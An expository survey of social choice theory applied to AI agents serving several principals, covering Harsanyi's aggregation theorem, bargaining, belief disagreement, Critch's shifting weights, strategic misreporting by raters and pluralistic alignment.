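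The aim of interpersonal comparison is to establish how much the holiday matters to each of them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk discuss several possible measures, including the number of just-noticeable steps of pleasure between two outcomes. If Ann could notice 20 steps between her worst and best holidays and Bob 60, then k would be 3. This assumes that well-being consists of pleasure and that one step is worth the same to everybody, so a more sensitive person counts for more. Harsanyi thought that people who accept the premises must act as if they made such comparisons, even without the facts to support them. He thought this was much like the way a rational gambler must act as if they assigned probabilities.

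John Nash's bargaining solution avoids comparing the two people's utilities. It maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without an agreement. Tripling Bob's numbers triples every product, so the choice stays the same. If the fallback is each person's worst holiday, the best agreement is a lottery with about an 83% chance of the city and a 17% chance of the mountains. But if Ann's fallback is a trip with a friend, worth 0.5 to her, the chance of the mountains rises to 58%. Bargaining therefore favours whoever has the better alternative, which may be realistic but unfair.

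The lottery also shows that the weights don't always determine what the robot should do. When k is 0.86, the mountains and the city tie, so a robot that maximises the weighted sum has no reason to choose the city five times in six. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) lists this among the problems that people negotiating over a shared machine would have to solve.

### Should the agent ever toss a coin?

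Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a fair group may violate the axioms. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it equally. With equal weights, giving it to either patient has a total utility of 1, and so does tossing a coin. By the independence axiom, a mixture of two equally good options is exactly as good as either, but many people think the coin toss is fairer. Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* includes this objection among the doubts about whether axioms that suit one person's choices also suit an impartial ranking.

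The problem gets worse if the weights differ slightly. If the robot gives Bob 1% more weight than Ann, Bob will get every indivisible thing that he and Ann want equally, however many there are.

One reply is to count "Ann gets the kidney after a fair toss" and "Ann gets the kidney without one" as different outcomes. Independence then allows the group to prefer the toss. If Ann and Bob care about being treated fairly, their utilities will include fairness, and the theorem still holds. But if neither cares, a group that prefers the toss violates the Pareto condition, because no member shares that preference. Anyone who still thinks the toss is better has to give up one of Harsanyi's premises.

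### Is the weighted sum utilitarian?

Harsanyi took the theorem to support utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. Amartya Sen, and later John Weymark, objected that the theorem concerns sums of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which need not measure well-being. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. If two people have 5 units of well-being each, their utilities add up to about 4.5. If one has 10 and the other 0, they add up to about 3.2. Total well-being is the same in both cases, but the sum of utilities is higher when well-being is divided equally. Prioritarians also prefer the equal division, because they give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off.

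Someone with a square-root utility function is also cautious, preferring 5 units for certain to an even chance of 10 or nothing. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk therefore think Sen is right that the theorem alone doesn't establish utilitarianism, but they stress that it links attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality. The theorem leads to utilitarianism if people should be neutral about risks to their own well-being, and to prioritarianism if they should be cautious.

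Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning whether "well-being" had a precise scale to begin with. A box that is "twice the size" of another could have twice the volume or twice the height. Similarly, people may agree that one life is better than another even if there is no fact about how many times larger one improvement is than another. It is then reasonable to define the scale using choices between gambles. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) also defend the theorem's relevance. They assume that the utilitarian ranking of sure outcomes can be extended to a ranking of gambles that meets Harsanyi's conditions, and conclude that the theorem's sum is then a weighted version of the utilitarian sum.

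Greaves accepts a separate criticism, that the theorem supports at most a *weighted* sum of well-being. For an agent that should match preferences, this matters more than the dispute about the meaning of well-being. The strict definition doesn't require utilities to measure welfare, but someone must still choose the weights before the robot can book a holiday.

### When the principals have different beliefs

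When people disagree about the probabilities, which they haven't so far, the Pareto condition can conflict with the theorem's other conditions. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler illustrated this in 2004 with a duel. Suppose two people each value winning at 1, losing at −2 and not fighting at 0, and each is 90% sure of winning. Both expect 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 from the duel, so the Pareto condition requires the group to prefer it too. But their utilities add up to −1 whoever wins, so a robot that maximises the unweighted sum will refuse to arrange the duel, whatever probabilities it assigns.

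In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) assume that a group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs and its values only on their values, that the group adopts any belief its members all share, and that its decisions are always Pareto-optimal. They prove that the only procedures that meet these conditions take the group's beliefs from a single member, a dictator. Mongin (1995) reaches similar conclusions from different axioms in *Consistent Bayesian aggregation*. Except in special cases, weak versions of the Pareto condition lead to a dictator, and the strong version leads to a contradiction unless the members have the same probabilities or the same utilities.

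As Qu explains, Mongin later argued that unanimity like theirs is spurious because the duellists can't both be right. Gilboa and colleagues therefore restrict the Pareto condition to choices that don't involve disagreement about probabilities. The group's utility function is then a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs.

When a group averages its members' probabilities, the result can depend on whether it averages before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose Ann thinks a claim is 90% likely and Bob thinks it is 50% likely, for an average of 70%. They then see evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true. Updating the average gives 90%, but updating each person's probability first and then averaging gives 89%. Dietrich (2021) shows in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* that a group can avoid such inconsistencies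 by combining beliefs geometrically and adding up values, and that, given continuity and a minimal Pareto condition, only rules of this kind do so. In this example, the geometric method multiplies Ann's and Bob's odds, 9 and 1, and takes the square root, which gives odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. After the evidence, the group's probability is 92% whether it updates before or after pooling.

### Weights that shift

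Critch keeps the full Pareto condition and drops the requirement that the agent have a single set of beliefs. In Critch's example, a robot will either give a cake to one of two people, again called Ann and Bob, or split it between them. Half a cake is worth 20 to each person, and a whole cake is worth 30. Ann is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. They know they disagree, and neither changes their mind.

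If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives Ann the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, but no fixed weights would produce it. If Ann has more than two thirds of the weight, the robot always gives her the cake. If she has less than one third, it always gives Bob the cake, and if she has an amount in between, it always splits the cake.

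To see which weights would work, start with the robot's objective before it sees anything. Any Pareto-optimal policy maximises w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] for some weights, where each expectation uses that person's own beliefs. Once the robot has made an observation o, the part of this sum that it can still affect is

w₁P₁(o) × E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o) × E₂[U₂ | o],

where P₁(o) and P₂(o) are the probabilities that the two people gave to that observation. The robot must therefore multiply each person's weight by the probability they gave to what it saw.

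Suppose both weights start at 0.5 and the cake looks red. Ann's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Dividing both by their total gives 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Ann the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 3, so Ann gets the cake.

Critch also describes the agent as acting as if it were unsure whether a hidden coin had picked Ann or Bob, where the person picked has the correct beliefs about the world and the utilities to maximise. A red cake is then evidence that the coin picked Ann. If Ann and Bob have the same beliefs, their weights never change, and the agent maximises Harsanyi's fixed sum. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), a later version of the work, proves the same special case.

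The shifts can become extreme. Suppose Ann and Bob each repeat their own prediction for five cakes, treating the cakes as independent, and all five look red. The ratio of their weights is then 9⁵ (59,049) to 1, and the robot practically ignores Bob from then on, even in decisions unrelated to cakes. Bob would have agreed to this beforehand because he thought the chance of five red cakes was only 1 in 100,000.

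The cake bet resembles the duel, since each person expects to win at the other's expense. Their utilities will add up to 30 whichever colour appears, compared with 40 if the robot splits the cake. So someone who rejects spurious unanimity also has reason to reject Critch's policy. But Critch aims to make it easier for rivals, such as two nations, to share one machine instead of building two, and they may refuse to share it if they can see a deal that both would prefer.

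### Principals who misreport

All these methods require information about people's preferences, which people may have reasons to misstate. Suppose the robot uses equal range and asks Ann and Bob for their utilities. If both are honest, it books the city, which is worth 0.4 to Ann. If Ann claims the city is worth only 0.2 to her, the totals are 1 for the mountains, 0.9 for the city and 1 for the beach, so the robot tosses a coin between the mountains and the beach. Ann's expected utility rises from 0.4 to 0.5, while Bob's falls from 0.7 to 0.5.

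No voting rule removes this problem entirely. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to rules that choose one option without using chance, when people may have any preferences. Under such a rule, if nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences, then either one person always gets their way or at most two options can ever win.

Fickinger and colleagues apply this result to multi-principal assistance games, in which one robot learns from several people and then acts for all of them. An assistance game with one human is a common-payoff game, but with several humans, the robot maximises an aggregate while each human maximises their own utility, so a human may teach the robot something false. In a grid-world simulation, a robot inferred one reward function from two people's pooled demonstrations. A person did best by demonstrating honestly when their partner had similar tastes, but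 when the partner's tastes were very different, the researchers found a misleading route that worked better.

However, to mislead the robot through her actions, Ann may have to make choices that are worse for her. To make the robot believe that the city is worth 0.2 to her, she might have to turn down a city trip for a 30% chance of the mountains, with the beach otherwise. She would lose 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, exactly what she gains each time the lie changes the robot's booking. If she had to make as many of these choices as the robot makes later, she would gain nothing. In a second paper, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) prove that people reveal their preferences straightforwardly if they earn a large enough share of the rewards through their own actions.

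Companies that train language models on people's ratings face a similar problem. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in the worst case, one dishonest rater can make an existing method fail almost completely by exaggerating a preference about a feature that is irrelevant to everyone. But with k raters, a method that never rewards dishonesty may achieve only 1/k of the best possible welfare, for example because it follows one rater whom all the others disagree with.

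One proposed compromise estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median on each feature. If three raters' values are 2, 5 and 9, the median is 5. If the last rater claims 100 instead of 9, the median stays at 5, but the average rises from 5.3 to 35.7. The method is approximately strategyproof, meaning nobody can gain much by lying, and it approaches the best policy as the number of raters and the amount of data increase. The proof assumes that the system can vary the features independently, which may not hold in practice.

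Another way out is to pick one person at random and do what that person wants. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rule, called "random dictatorship", is strategyproof in its model, meaning that nobody has a reason to lie about what they want. For Ann and Bob, it gives an even chance of the mountains or the beach, worth 0.5 to each. The total is 1, compared with 1.1 for the city, the compromise this rule never picks.

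### One function or several?

Training a single reward model on many people's judgements aggregates their preferences. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the usual training method ranks answers by Borda score, which is the chance that a random person prefers an answer to a random alternative.

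Adding a near-duplicate answer can change which answer this rule ranks first. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B. Now add a slightly worse version of B, which everyone ranks just below B. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, for a score of 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and the worse version 100% of the time, for an average score of 0.7. B now comes first, although nobody's opinion of A and B has changed. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so this could easily happen by accident. Giving less weight to answers with many near-duplicates reduces the problem, but someone has to define when two answers are similar.

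Comparisons also give little information about how strongly people feel. If a population splits evenly between two answers, everyone may be nearly indifferent, or each half may strongly prefer its own answer. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to distinguish these cases, under some assumptions about people's preferences.

A majority's preferences may not fit any utility function. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a cycle, so no utility function can represent them. Some recent methods therefore aim for a probability distribution over answers, which here would give each answer a probability of one third. Others train several reward models, each for a different part of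 the population, and then show users a range of answers or choose the model that suits each user.

These plural systems work well when each person can have a different outcome, as when a chatbot answers Ann and Bob separately, but not when they must share one, as when they choose a holiday together. For shared decisions, giving the agent a single utility function rules out little. If the principals have the same beliefs and the agent may randomise, Critch's analysis implies that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. Any other rule either leads to one of these policies or passes up a change that would help at least one principal and hurt none. Social choice theory can still help to select the weights, or justify passing up such a change for the sake of honesty or fairness.

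The choice of rule is partly a moral one. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that equal weighting, protecting the worst-off and seeking consensus express different priorities, and that safety limits also need justifying because they may suppress some groups' views more than others'. *Position* (2026) supports pluralism but wants a non-negotiable minimum standard, and accepts that this would exclude a vast array of people's actual preferences. Such a standard can't be derived by adding up those same preferences. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, concludes that institutions have to keep deciding whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what tradeoffs, and that the people it affects need ways to contest those decisions.
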